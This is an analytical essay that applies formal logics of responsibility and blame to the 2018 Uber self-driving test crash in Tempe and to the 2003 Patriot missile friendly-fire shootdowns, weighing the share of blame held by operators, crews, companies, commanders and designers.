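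Ahrenbach encodes the flight mode, the airspeed readings and the pilot's command at that moment. Instrument readings vary continuously, so he divides them into ranges, such as 0 to 10 degrees nose-up. The aircraft did not record one of the three airspeed readings, which he assumes was correct. Each action has one condition for being possible and a stricter one for being safe. Pulling up sharply was safe only if the airspeed readings agreed and the aircraft was in its normal flight mode, which protects against a stall.

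The logic also has an axiom that a pilot acts only if he believes the action is safe. Ahrenbach uses a proof-checking program to prove that the pilot did not know that the safety condition held and was unaware that he did not know it. He gets the same result for two other crashes, Copa Airlines Flight 201 and Asiana Airlines Flight 214.

This fits the official finding that the Air France pilot lacked critical information, but Ahrenbach also proves that the same conclusion follows whenever any pilot does something unsafe. The conclusion comes mostly from the axiom, so it is less informative about this pilot than it seems. The axiom would also be a poor assumption for Tempe. If the operator looked down when it was unsafe, the logic would imply that she did not realize she was unsure it was safe. That would rule out recklessness, which her guilty plea required, before anyone had looked at the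 evidence.

In *Catching cognitive biases in an erroneous decision making process*, Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues reason backward from the pilots' actions to what they might have believed. They divide part of the same Air France flight into four steps and list what the pilots could observe and what they did at each. They also list seven rules a pilot would know, for example that the stall alarm indicates a stall. The pilots' actions contradict these rules, so a program searches for the smallest sets of rules, beliefs and observations that the pilots could have ignored for their actions to be consistent.

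The program found 903 possible scenarios. Some match all three factors in the French investigators' account: the pilot may have taken the aircraft's vibration as a sign of high speed, failed to notice the stall alarm, and thought the alarm irrelevant because another instrument indicated that he should pull up. Others differ from that account but are plausible, including one in which the pilot does not connect the alarm with a stall, perhaps because of poor training. Some are absurd, such as one in which a professional pilot ignores every rule for recognizing either a stall or excessive speed.

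Fouillard and colleagues treat scenarios that fit known cognitive biases as more plausible, but they had to compare these scenarios with the official account by hand. A poster from the French laboratory LMF gives 900,000 belief states for the same flight, presumably from a more detailed model.

*An incremental diagnosis algorithm of human erroneous decision making* (Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the method that distinguishes four kinds of error: preferring one piece of information to another, misremembering, failing to notice something, and reasoning badly. This version represents memory with rules that keep a belief in place until something changes it, so a pilot who has changed a setting may still believe the old one is active.

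If four actions have 903 possible explanations, a person's actions are weak evidence of her beliefs. The Tempe model avoids this problem by representing only what the operator could observe, so it cannot distinguish an operator who had stopped thinking about the danger from one who knew about it and looked down anyway.

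## What the ability-and-knowledge tests say about Tempe

The verdict on the operator depends on how late she could have braked and still missed Herzberg. The NTSB's figures put that deadline about 2 seconds before impact, but it was probably closer to 1.1 seconds, so an attentive operator would have had more time than the official estimate implies.

### How late the operator could have braked

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped the car by braking as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight section of road, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection. Those events came 3.9 and 5.6 seconds before impact, so the driver had to brake at least 2.0 or 2.1 seconds before impact. According to a footnote, the car would have taken 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph when braking at 0.92 g.

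The investigators seem to have subtracted this stopping time from the time left before the impact. Subtracting 2.1 from 5.6 gives exactly 3.5, and subtracting it from 3.9 gives 1.8, which is close to 1.9. But the car reached Herzberg in 5.6 seconds because it was traveling at almost full speed, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same ground. What matters is whether it could stop within the distance that was left. For a speed v of 19.7 meters per second (44 mph) and a deceleration a of 9.0 meters per second squared (0.92 g):

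- The stopping time is v/a, or about 2.2 seconds.
- The stopping distance is v²/2a, or about 21 meters (70 feet).
- The time the car needs to cover that distance without braking is v/2a, or about 1.1 seconds.

A car braking steadily to a stop averages half its original speed, so the last figure is always half the first. The measured distances give a similar answer. The car was 243 feet away when it left the curve, and it needed about 73 feet to stop from the speed it was going. That left 170 feet, or 2.6 seconds of travel, to respond, compared with the NTSB's 1.9 seconds.

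The calculation assumes full braking force from the start. If the force took a few tenths of a second to build up, the deadline would be closer to 1.3 seconds. The NTSB's 2-second deadline is about right for a driver who brakes at only 0.5 g, so it is still useful as a cautious figure.

The car did not have to stop to miss Herzberg, because she was walking out of its path. The damage was slightly toward the passenger side, the side she was heading for, so she may have needed only another 3 feet or so to get clear. At Green's estimate of her walking speed, that would have taken half a second. Braking at about 0.16 g from 3 seconds before impact, or at 0.32 g from 2 seconds before, would have delayed the car by that much. For a driver braking hard, though, the latest time to start braking was about 1.0 second before impact to delay the car enough, compared with 1.1 seconds to stop it. Both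 bicycle tires left marks on the bumper, so the car might still have clipped the back wheel.

The other unknown is how long the operator needed to respond. The NTSB does not give a standard reaction time, so any figure is an assumption. On the night of the crash, the operator took about 1.7 seconds to brake after looking up.

| Assumed time from looking up to braking | Latest time to look up, with a 1.1-second deadline | Latest time to look up, with the NTSB's 2-second deadline |
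|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.1 seconds before impact | 3.0 |
| 1.7 seconds | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 2 seconds | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 3 seconds | 4.1 | 5.0 |

If responding took 2 seconds, the operator's last chance to avoid the crash was about 3 seconds before impact. In the model with one-second steps, it was 4 seconds before impact, because the model has no decision point between deadlines of 2 seconds and 1 second.

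### The operator at four moments

At the start of the trip, the operator had a plan to watch the road and brake for a person. The plan was uniform because it did not depend on knowing who would be in the road. But it could not prevent every collision, since someone might step out from behind an obstacle a second before the car arrived. If the outcome formula is the broad one, "the car hits a person," then she did not know how to prevent the harm unless she refused to drive.

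A narrower formula, "the car hits someone who has been in plain view for at least 3.5 seconds," is more reasonable. The plan prevents this harm if the operator responds within 2 seconds. Herzberg fits the description, because she was within an attentive driver's normal scan for 3.9 seconds. On this formula, the operator knew how to prevent the harm before the car left the garage. The operator also had the means, since she could take control at any time by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob on the console.

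At the 6-second glance, the operator did not know that anyone was crossing, and she would not have known immediately even if she had been watching. The same plan was still open to her, and it would have worked whether someone was crossing or the road was empty. She is therefore strategically backward responsible, as *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* defines the term.

After the operator looked down, she could still have braked in time if she had looked up again within about 3 seconds. It matters that she looked down for 5 seconds because a brief look at the tablet to record an event would probably have been harmless.

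When the operator looked up 1 second before impact, she could see the danger but could no longer prevent the collision. Even if she had braked at full force that instant, faster than any real driver could respond, the car would probably have reached Herzberg's path at about 13 mph, perhaps just after Herzberg had cleared it. Steering left, behind Herzberg, might have needed less room, but the operator took almost all of the remaining second to begin turning the wheel.

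The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to act. It gave her no usable information, so an investigator should not count it as a warning she ignored.

The operator had no options in the last second, so she cannot be blamed for reacting badly then. This does not excuse her, because the definition requires only one earlier moment at which she knew how to prevent the harm.

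### Uber's options before the trip

ATG could have prevented the crash by not testing, just as the operator could have by refusing to drive. It is more useful to ask whether ATG could have tested on public roads and still protected someone in Herzberg's position.

The following estimates allow 2 seconds for the operator to respond to any prompt. The brakes had to come on at least 1.1 seconds before the impact for the car to stop.

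| Safeguard | Seconds before impact when braking begins | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| A second operator notices Herzberg a second after the car leaves the curve and shouts | 0.9 | Slightly too late |
| A chime sounds after the operator has looked down for 2 seconds | 2.0 | Yes |
| A chime sounds after she has looked down for 4 seconds | 0 | No |
| Volvo's collision warning sounds | 0.5 | No |
| Volvo's automatic braking activates | 1.4 | In 17 of 20 simulations |
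| The car slows gently after she has looked down for 2 seconds | 4.0 | Yes |

The table probably understates the value of a second operator and a chime, since both could have kept the operator's eyes on the road. A chime set to sound after the operator looked away for 3 seconds would have sounded about six times in the last 3 minutes before the crash. The camera system that ATG installed after the crash also sends a report to a supervisor each time it sounds an alert.

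Volvo's braking would have helped even if nobody looked up, but ATG could not simply have left it on in March 2018 because of the radar interference and the conflict between braking commands. It could either solve those problems first or test without that protection. It could also have tested at lower speeds. When ATG returned to public roads in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 mph. At that speed, full braking stops a car in about 23 feet.

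Gentle slowing, like Volvo's automatic braking, does not rely on anyone to respond. Slowing at about 0.1 g from 4 seconds before the impact would have delayed the car's arrival by half a second. The operator's gaze alone would have triggered the slowdown, so ATG would not have needed to know whether anyone was crossing. Slowing carries a risk of being hit from behind, but gentle braking keeps that risk fairly low.

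ATG already had most of the parts for this. The ADS would slow the car gradually if an operator failed to take over at the end of a mapped route, and each car had a camera facing the operator. It lacked software to detect in real time where the operator was looking. ATG had a system that could do this within nine months of the crash, so it could probably have had one earlier.

Whether ATG therefore *knew how* to prevent the death is debatable. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* assumes that players are aware of their own possible actions, but nothing in the NTSB's findings indicates that anyone at ATG had considered slowing the car when its operator looked away. If an option the company overlooked still counts, ATG is responsible by the same test as the operator. Otherwise, ATG had no plan that was sure to work, but it would still have a high degree of blameworthiness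 on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, because several of its options would have made a death much less likely.

### What people at ATG knew and what they could have found out

ATG's software designers knew that the ADS did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing mid-block, and that it would withhold hard braking for a second in an emergency. Supervisors knew that some operators used their phones while driving. Together, these facts describe the crash fairly well, since a person crossed mid-block, the software failed to predict it, and the operator was looking at a phone.

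The knowledge was distributed within one company. ATG as a whole had the information even if no single employee did. Nobody at ATG had the full-time job of assessing such risks together, so scattered knowledge is a weak excuse for the company, though a better one for an individual engineer. After the crash, ATG let any employee report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop.

The NTSB's factual report on the automation adds that ATG had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash. The report does not identify these changes, so they are only weak evidence that the company had recognized the faults that mattered in Tempe.

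Supervisors could easily have found out more. The Tempe center had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, about 16 operators each. A supervisor could have watched a random ten minutes of video for each operator in less than three hours. On the night of the crash, the operator was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, so almost any ten-minute sample of that trip would have shown her doing it. A check before the crash could have caught her only if she had also looked down on earlier trips, and no one has published a similar analysis of those.

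The designers could have learned about gaze monitoring from the NTSB. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked six manufacturers of partly automated cars to develop better ways to detect and alert disengaged drivers. ATG was testing a different kind of system, but it relied on a human monitor in much the same way.

Definitions based on knowledge cover only what someone actually knew, so a company can benefit from not looking. ATG had recordings of its operators but rarely watched them. Its ignorance of their behavior is like the operator's ignorance of the road, since ATG and the operator each had a simple way to find out.

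### The ADS had the data and the operator had the brake

For about 4.6 seconds, the ADS was tracking an object in the road while the only person who could brake was looking elsewhere. The ADS resembles the observer who can see which button is safe but has no buttons to press. This comparison is useful as long as we treat the ADS only as a source of information, because *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* requires a responsible party to be able to plan and act intentionally. The ADS could not decide whether to warn anyone, since people at ATG had already made that decision.

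Whether the ADS and the operator together had enough information depends on whether we count the raw sensor readings or only the software's predictions. The sensor readings were probably sufficient about 4.5 seconds before the impact, when ATG's later software recognized Herzberg in the same data. But until 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software in the car placed her outside its path or planned a way around her. If we count only its predictions, the ADS and the operator had the crucial information roughly a tenth of a second before the braking deadline, too late for a human to use it.

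But the ADS could have warned the operator without a correct prediction. By 4.2 seconds before the impact, it had changed its classification of the object twice. It could have sounded an alert meaning only "look up, there is something in the road that the software cannot identify." If the operator had taken 2 seconds to respond, she would have braked about 2.2 seconds before the impact. She would have glanced at a harmless object and carried on.

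An alert that sounded whenever the ADS reclassified an object would have caused false alarms. The NTSB does not report how often the ADS reclassified harmless objects. If it did so every few seconds, operators would soon have learned to ignore the sound. An alert limited to objects that were in the roadway ahead and kept changing class might have been tolerable, but ATG would have had to test it.

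Naumov and Tao's formula for the duty to warn holds if one party knew how another could have prevented the harm. With ATG as the first party and the operator as the second, it was true before the trip started, because ATG knew that she could prevent a collision like this one by watching and braking, and had trained her to do so. ATG had also warned her in a general sense. But it did not give her a timely warning during the drive, when the car's sensors were detecting something she had not noticed.

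The formula does not distinguish between a general instruction to watch the road and an alert. The difference matters here because an instruction does little for an operator who has already looked away, while an alert is designed for that situation.

### Herzberg, Volvo and Arizona

**Herzberg** also had a safe plan, which was to wait for the car to pass. She could have seen the car and its headlights from about 350 feet away. She could probably have stopped short of its lane as late as about 2 seconds before the impact, after the operator's last chance to look up in time. Arizona law required her to yield outside a crosswalk, but it also required drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians.

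On the simplest version of the test, the pedestrian knew how to prevent the collision, but this assumes that she noticed the car and judged its speed correctly, which the NTSB could not establish. The methamphetamine level in her blood strongly suggested impairment, which investigators thought might explain her decision to cross. She may also have expected the car to slow down for her, as most drivers would. Her mistake mainly endangered herself, and the operator was there partly to catch predictable mistakes by pedestrians.

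**Volvo** gave ATG the access it needed to switch off the factory braking automatically whenever the ADS was on. It could have refused that access until the two systems were compatible. But Volvo did not control how many people ATG put in the car or how closely ATG supervised them, and its braking failed to prevent a collision in three of its own simulations. It therefore did not know how to prevent the collision without stopping the project, so its share of the responsibility seems small.

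**Arizona** had allowed testing since 2015 under an order that specifically required only that someone could direct the car if necessary. The state could have required an application and a safety plan, as California had since 2014. That might not have changed much, because California mainly required trained operators who actively monitored the car, and ATG could have met that requirement on paper.

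Pennsylvania's later guidance is closer to what was needed. At speeds above 25 mph, it calls for either a second operator or enhanced training for a lone one. State officials said the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance, so it would be unfair to assume Arizona could have written the same rules beforehand. Short of banning tests, Arizona had no plan sure to work, but it could have reduced the risk at little cost.

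### The verdicts compared with the blame

The following verdicts are original and depend on the assumptions above.

| Party | Last good chance to prevent the crash | Did it know how? | Blame assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | About 3 seconds before impact | Yes | NTSB: probable cause. Convicted of endangerment |
| ATG's designers | Before the trip | Yes, if an overlooked option counts | NTSB: company's risk assessment contributed. No charges |
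| ATG's supervisors | Before the trip | Not for certain, but they could have found out who was using a phone | NTSB: company's oversight contributed. No charges |
| Herzberg | About 2 seconds before impact | Yes, if she noticed the car and judged its speed correctly | NTSB: her crossing contributed |
| Volvo | Before testing began | No | None |
| Arizona | Before testing began | No, short of a ban | NTSB: weak oversight contributed |

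The operator shares responsibility for the death. This conclusion is closer to the NTSB's list of causes than to the result in the criminal courts, where only she faced charges. The difference does not prove that prosecutors should have charged ATG, since knowing how to prevent a death and failing to do so is not in itself a crime. It does count against treating the company's part as only background to her mistake, because several of its safeguards would probably have worked that night even if she had behaved the same way.

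The verdict on the operator would change if an attentive person needed 3 seconds or more to respond. She would then have braked 0.9 seconds before the impact at best, and the car would still have reached Herzberg's path at about 18 mph. The verdict would also change if Herzberg became visible only 2 seconds before the impact, as the dash-camera video suggests, but the investigators' site visits make that unlikely. Finally, it would change if nobody can keep watch in a car like this for a whole shift, because the operator could not then have fully carried out a plan to watch the road.

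Even if ATG expected her to read work messages while the car was moving, she could have ignored them and watched the road, so the result of the test would be the same. But that expectation would make her choice much easier to excuse and the company's choice harder to excuse.

The verdict on ATG is less certain because it depends on whether the company could have had reliable gaze detection in March 2018, and on whether the car could have slowed down, without causing other crashes, each time an operator looked away. If either was impossible, ATG did not strictly know how to prevent the death while continuing to test. It would still have chosen to put a car on the road at 45 mph with one person in it, no independent braking and almost no checks on whether that person was watching.

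## What the same tests say about the Patriot crews

Whether the crew that shot down the Tornado knew how to prevent the harm depends on how we define the harm. If it means hitting a friendly aircraft, they could have prevented it by never firing. If it also includes harm to the crew, neither firing nor holding fire was sure to prevent it. The models of the two shootdowns are original, like the Tempe model.

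### Fire or hold

In the simplest model of the Tornado engagement, the track is either a friendly aircraft whose IFF does not reply or an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The crew would have seen the same symbol and no IFF reply in both cases, so they could not tell which it was. The model assumes that a Patriot missile never misses and that an anti-radiation missile always hits the battery if the crew holds fire.

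| What the track really is | Fire | Hold fire |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft | Two airmen die | Nobody is harmed |
| Anti-radiation missile | Nobody is harmed | The missile hits the battery |

Let φ be "the battery shoots down a friendly aircraft." Holding fire makes φ false whether the track is an aircraft or a missile, so under Naumov and Tao's definition the crew knew how to prevent φ and are blamable for it. Let ψ be "the battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, or a missile hits the battery." Firing makes ψ true if the track is an aircraft, and holding fire makes ψ true if it is a missile, so no uniform strategy prevents ψ and the crew are not blamable for it.

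One of Naumov and Tao's axioms, Blame for Known Cause, explains why the verdict can change in only one direction:

K_C(φ → ψ) → (B_C ψ → (φ → B_C φ))

If C knew beforehand (K_C) that φ would bring about ψ, and C is blamable for ψ, then C is also blamable for φ if φ happened. The reverse does not follow. Once an aircraft is down, adding other harms to the formula can excuse the crew but cannot make them blamable. At the extreme, the formula is always true, and nobody is blamable for it.

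Anyone who widens the formula therefore has to justify each addition. Adding the danger to the battery is easy to justify, because the crew's lives were at stake and the troops nearby depended on them for missile defense. In Tempe, watching the road worked for both a narrow formula and a wider one, but the Patriot crew had no equally obvious plan.

How the crew could have held fire depends on the battery's mode. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the system required human approval for each engagement and that the operator accepted its mistaken identification. If so, doing nothing would have saved the Tornado, whereas in automatic mode someone would have had to step in to stop the launch. The crew could have held fire in either mode, so the verdicts are the same.

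### Where to count the danger to the battery

Including the danger in the formula causes the same problem as the hopeless state in the button game. A crew who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance of a missile would then be as blameless as a crew who were nearly certain of it.

We could instead keep the narrow formula and limit which strategies count as available. If a crew is not allowed to leave its battery undefended, the model excludes "never fire", and the crew can no longer prevent the shootdown. Central Command's finding that the crew had followed the rules of engagement resembles this reasoning. But according to the Ministry of Defence, the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defense. Because this was permission rather than an order, the crew could presumably have held fire without breaking the rules. This approach would also let an organization excuse its staff by forbidding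 them to do the safe thing, so it is more useful for finding out who wrote the rules than for judging the people who followed them.

A cost term seems best for judging the crew. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the outcome is still "the battery shoots down a friendly aircraft," but the danger of holding fire reduces the blame for firing. The reduction depends on how likely a missile was and how much harm it would have done.

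### An example with invented numbers

The Defense Science Board counted more than 4,000 coalition flights for each enemy missile. For illustration only, suppose that a battery encounters 4,000 friendly aircraft for every anti-radiation missile, and that 99 percent of real missiles produce the missile symbol with no IFF reply. Suppose also that a missile hitting the battery would kill four soldiers, while shooting down a Tornado kills two airmen.

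If one friendly aircraft in 10,000 produces the same display, 4,000 flights produce an average of 0.4 false alarms for every 0.99 genuine ones. The chance that an alarm is genuine is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.4), or 71 percent. Firing would result in an average of 0.29 × 2 = 0.58 deaths, and holding fire would result in 0.71 × 4, or about 2.85.

| Friendly aircraft that produce a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is genuine | Expected deaths if the crew fires | Expected deaths if the crew holds | Degree of blameworthiness for firing |
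|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 71% | 0.58 | 2.85 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 33% | 1.34 | 1.32 | 0.49 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 1.60 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

In the last column, the soldiers at the battery count as a single agent and N, the number that controls how much cost matters, is 5. In the top row, firing raises the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft from 0 to 0.29, and the cost to the agent of holding fire is 2.85, so the degree of blame is 0.29 × (5 − 2.85)/5, or 0.12. It is above zero even though firing was the better choice, because it measures blame only for shooting down the aircraft.

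Firing is the better choice until the false-alarm rate reaches about 1 in 2,000, and above that rate holding is better. The know-how test with the wider formula excuses the crew in all three rows, so it doesn't account for which choice was better, and that ought to matter.

The ratio of 4,000 to 1 is probably too favorable to firing, because the nine missiles used to calculate it were all ballistic. If anti-radiation missiles were ten times rarer than ballistic ones, the crew should have fired only if false alarms were rarer than about 1 in 20,000.

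No crew could have worked this out at the console, and this crew did not know the false-alarm rate. The measure is based on what the crew could reasonably believe. Because they were trained to trust the computer, they could reasonably have thought false alarms were very rare, so their degree of blameworthiness was probably low.

### What else the crew could have tried

A third action would have helped only if its result differed between the two states and came in time.

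**Waiting** might have worked. The crew could have held fire until the last moment when a launch would stop a missile, then fired if the symbol was still there. This plan is uniform, and the British board thought a delay would probably have led the computer to reclassify the Tornado. A plan that would only probably have worked fails the know-how test, but waiting was still a better option than firing early. However, the crew had little training in recognizing false alarms, so they may not have known that waiting could change the symbol.

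It is also unclear how much longer the crew could have waited. The Cove gives three minutes from classification to destruction. If that figure is right and the crew decided within the British board's one minute, the launch and the missile's flight took about two minutes or more. If the launch and flight took much less, the crew had more than one minute to decide.

**Querying again** would not have helped. The Cove reports that the battery re-interrogated the track before firing. A second query can overcome a momentary glitch, but it can't distinguish an aircraft whose transponder has no power from a missile, because neither ever replies.

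To ask another unit, the crew had to use the voice relay through the neighboring battery. McCarthy thinks relay delays made it unlikely that the crew could have identified the Tornado in time, though he gives no measured delay. A minute might have been enough for one short question if somebody at the battalion was ready to answer, but the crew could not count on somebody being ready.

**Checking the track's history** is the most promising option. Bertuccelli's slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list it as something a crew can do when an IFF query leaves a track unidentified. The check did not require a link to another unit. If McCarthy's approximate timeline is right, the battery had detected the Tornado before the descent that made it resemble a missile. The crew could then have planned to check the history and fire only if the track had never flown like an aircraft. That plan would have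 prevented both harms in the wider formula.

In that case, the crew knew how to save both the Tornado and themselves, provided they knew that the history could settle the question, which they may not have. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing that said control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their airspace-tracking skills had "atrophied." With a minute to decide, a crew may not think of an option they have stopped practicing.

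The crew might also have considered switching off the radar so that the supposed missile had nothing to home in on. That would have left the nearby troops without missile defense, and some missiles of this kind keep flying toward a radar's last known position. This option does not appear in the published summaries, so we have no good basis for adding it to the model.

### Who could have identified the Tornado

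According to The Cove, air traffic control had cleared ZG710 to land. The controllers therefore knew that a Tornado was descending toward the base, but they did not control the launch. The Patriot crew did, without knowing what the track was. Together, the controllers and the crew had distributed knowledge that the track was friendly, so under Naumov and Tao's definition they are blamable as a group even for the wider formula. The battalion headquarters or the neighboring battery might also have supplied the missing information, but no public account establishes what either had on its screens.

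Other units might have discovered that the Tornado's IFF was not replying. A British Rapier missile unit regularly checked departing aircraft but did not log a fault for ZG710. McCarthy suggests the unit may have failed to query the aircraft or may have had faulty equipment. He also found no mention of an air traffic control system querying the Tornado during the mission. If someone had noticed a missing reply and told the pilot, he could have followed the procedures for returning without IFF.

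Naumov and Tao's formula for the duty to warn doesn't help much here. Even the Tornado's crew satisfy it, because they knew that any Patriot battery could spare them by not firing. But they didn't know that one was about to fire.

Since the crew and the controllers had no direct way to pool what they knew, it matters more who put the battery into service without its data link. McCarthy calls this a conscious decision, made so the battery could protect troops while its equipment was in transit. He cites no document for the decision, but someone must have known the equipment had not arrived. He criticizes the battalion headquarters for allowing it, though a higher command may have approved it.

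Commanders had more time than the crew and better options. Withdrawing the battery would have exposed troops to ballistic missiles, but commanders could have kept it in place and made its self-defense fire less likely to hit a friendly aircraft. McCarthy writes that the headquarters could have sent narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles by voice, and the crew could have entered them by hand. Commanders could also have tightened the battery's orders. The Cove says the battery was operating under "weapons tight," which allowed it to engage any target identified as hostile, and argues that such orders should account for how much of the airspace a crew can see.

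None of this was sure to work. Narrower criteria might have missed an unexpected type of missile, so the commanders are also excused under a strict know-how test. But they were probably more blameworthy than the crew on a measure based on what each would have had to give up to reduce the danger to aircraft, because the commanders could have done so without sacrificing the battery's main job.

### The order to ready the launchers

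If Hawley's 2017 account is right, the F/A-18 case needs a different model, because the effect of the tactical director's order depended on a setting at the batteries.

| Order | Effect in semi-automatic mode | Effect in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the launchers on standby | No launch | No launch |
| Bring the launchers to ready | The launchers wait for a decision | The first available launcher fires |
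| Switch to semi-automatic, then bring the launchers to ready | The launchers wait for a decision | The launchers wait for a decision |

If the harm is that a launcher fires before anyone has decided to fire, ordering the batteries to switch to semi-automatic mode first prevents it, whichever mode they were in. The director therefore knew how to prevent it without knowing the mode, assuming the director understood how the two modes worked. This is less clear if the harm also includes a ballistic missile getting through, because switching modes takes time and semi-automatic engagement may be too slow. Asking the batteries which mode they were in might have taken only a few seconds.

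Hawley also considers it possible that the director knew the mode but forgot it under pressure. A model that assumes perfect memory would treat the director as fully informed. That assumption was reasonable for six seconds in a car but is less so for a command center in combat. If the director did forget, some of the responsibility shifts to whoever set up the standby rule, under which an order to prepare could launch a missile.

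The soldiers who carried out the order presumably knew that their battery was in automatic mode and that a ready launcher would fire. But they could not tell whether the director wanted to fire or only to prepare, though in automatic mode the order most naturally meant to fire.

The director knew what the order was for and the soldiers knew what it would do, so together they had enough information to prevent the launch. Unlike the Tornado battery and the air traffic controllers, they also had a working communication channel, because the order had just gone through it. A short reply such as "We're in automatic. Do you want to fire?" would have been enough, so they are responsible as a group. The soldiers' individual share seems small, because questioning an apparent order to fire could have led to deaths if the missile had been real.

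In Central Command's version, the command center ordered the launch, so the mode does not matter. The model is then much like the Tornado model, with a ballistic missile in place of an anti-radiation missile. According to The Washington Post, the second battery thought a missile was heading for both itself and the unit it was defending, so holding fire would have seemed even more dangerous.

The Army board's case for a reprimand concerns a later decision, whether to abort the missile in flight. Aborting it would have been safe only if the track was not a real threat, so the board was in effect claiming that the director could tell by then whether it was. Hawley argues that only the board could tell, and that its claim reflects hindsight bias. The recorded display might show whether the director could have known.

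### Designers and testers

Scharre treats the Patriot shootdowns as "normal accidents," which are unlikely at any given time but inevitable in the long run because nobody can anticipate every interaction in a complex system. This theory is a weak excuse for the Tornado shootdown because earlier exercises and tests had already revealed the problems with IFF and track classification, although perhaps nobody foresaw this exact combination of failures.

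Hawley's 2007 report adds that people assumed operators would compensate for the classification errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Reviewers often dismissed human performance problems as training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed.

In the invented example, the best choice depended on the false-alarm rate. Designers and testers had evidence of classification errors but did not pass it on to the crews. A warning would have taken almost no effort, so the cost term gives them little excuse. But a warning might not have saved the Tornado. If the false-alarm rate was 1 in 10,000, even a fully informed crew would have been right to fire. Apart from fixing the software, the designers had no plan that was sure to work.

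### The verdicts and the reasons for punishing no one

| Party | Did they know how to prevent the harm? | Blameworthiness once cost counts | Official outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado battery's crew | Yes, if the harm is only the loss of the aircraft. Otherwise no, unless they knew the track history would settle it | Probably low | No negligence found; no discipline |
| Commanders who let the battery operate without its data link | Not for certain | Probably higher than the crew's | British board criticized the battery's isolation and rules |
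| Tactical director, F/A-18 | On Hawley's account, yes, if the harm is an unintended launch. On Central Command's, as for the Tornado crew | Unclear | Army board recommended a reprimand; Central Command planned no discipline |
| Soldiers who readied the launcher | Only together with the director | Probably low | No discipline planned |
| Designers and testers | Not for certain | Probably higher than the crew's | No known penalty |

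The American Forces Press Service reported that Central Command cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado because they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The model largely supports this. But the British board found those rules inadequate, so the crew's excuse is a reason to look more closely at the people who wrote the rules. Hawley's defense that the crews did what they had been trained to do likewise raises questions about their trainers.

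The decision not to discipline anyone over the F/A-18 is harder to assess because the public summary, as NBC News noted, did not identify the violations of launch procedure. If someone skipped a required confirmation of the mode or the target before readying a launcher, that person had a safe option and ignored it. A violation that had no effect on the launch would matter much less.

Some of the missing evidence probably exists. McCarthy writes that the Tornado battery had an embedded data recorder. The Defense Science Board heard briefings on data sources for the friendly-fire incidents and on an additional assessment of the F/A-18 case, but its full report is classified. Even the full report may not answer every question, because the panel warned about insufficient data.

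The most important missing facts about the Tornado are when its track first appeared and whether anyone checked the track's history. The crew would be hard to excuse if they saw that it had been flying like an aircraft and fired anyway. But if the computer classified it as a missile as soon as the radar detected it, there was no earlier path to check. For the F/A-18, the verdict depends on the exact words of the order, the batteries' modes, and whether the track on the screen was White's aircraft or no real object.

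## Whether constant attention was something the operator could do

The verdict on the Tempe operator assumed that she could have watched the road for the whole trip. Experiments suggest that nobody can be sure of doing this perfectly. But to have a good chance of saving Herzberg, she mainly needed to avoid looking down for several seconds at a time, which is much easier.

### Experiments on vigilance and complacency

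People get worse at watching for rare events the longer they watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* treats an experiment by Mackworth as the foundation of the field. In that experiment, people monitored a simulated radar display for occasional signals, and their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes. Reaction times also tend to lengthen, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*.

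The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* says that vigilance "frequently and unwillingly declines over time." The word "unwillingly" matters for blame because someone who misses a signal while trying to watch has not chosen to miss it.

Complacency, a related problem, depends on how the automation behaves. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant or alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people detected substantially fewer of its failures when its reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very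 efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

That last result makes it harder to excuse the operator, because watching the road was almost her only task. She was not using the tablet, so the phone was her main distraction.

The comparison is limited because the participants worked in half-hour sessions with a routine that failed often enough to measure, while the operator had already completed her route 73 times in a car that rarely needed her to intervene. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

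The operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor. Her case depends on whether she could stay attentive for those 45 minutes, which is still long enough for vigilance to decline somewhat. ATG let operators drive for up to four and a half hours before a required break, which raises a serious question about whether anyone could stay alert for that long.

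### Drivers supervising automation

More recent experiments have used driving simulators. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 ordinary drivers at the University of Leeds. "Level 2" automation steers and controls speed but requires the driver to monitor it constantly. Each person completed four drives of about nine minutes, by day and after dark, with and without automation. The researchers told drivers that the automation could not respond to any hazard, so they had to watch at all times. About once a minute, a pedestrian or an oncoming car did something that was or could become dangerous.

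The drivers first looked at the dangerous pedestrians and cars at about the same time whether or not the automation was on. But with it on, they took longer to brake or steer, by about 0.6 seconds for a pedestrian crossing from the right and about 1 second for a turning car or a pedestrian crossing from the left. Darkness delayed the first look at a pedestrian from the left by about half a second but had no significant effect on when drivers responded to any of the three dangers.

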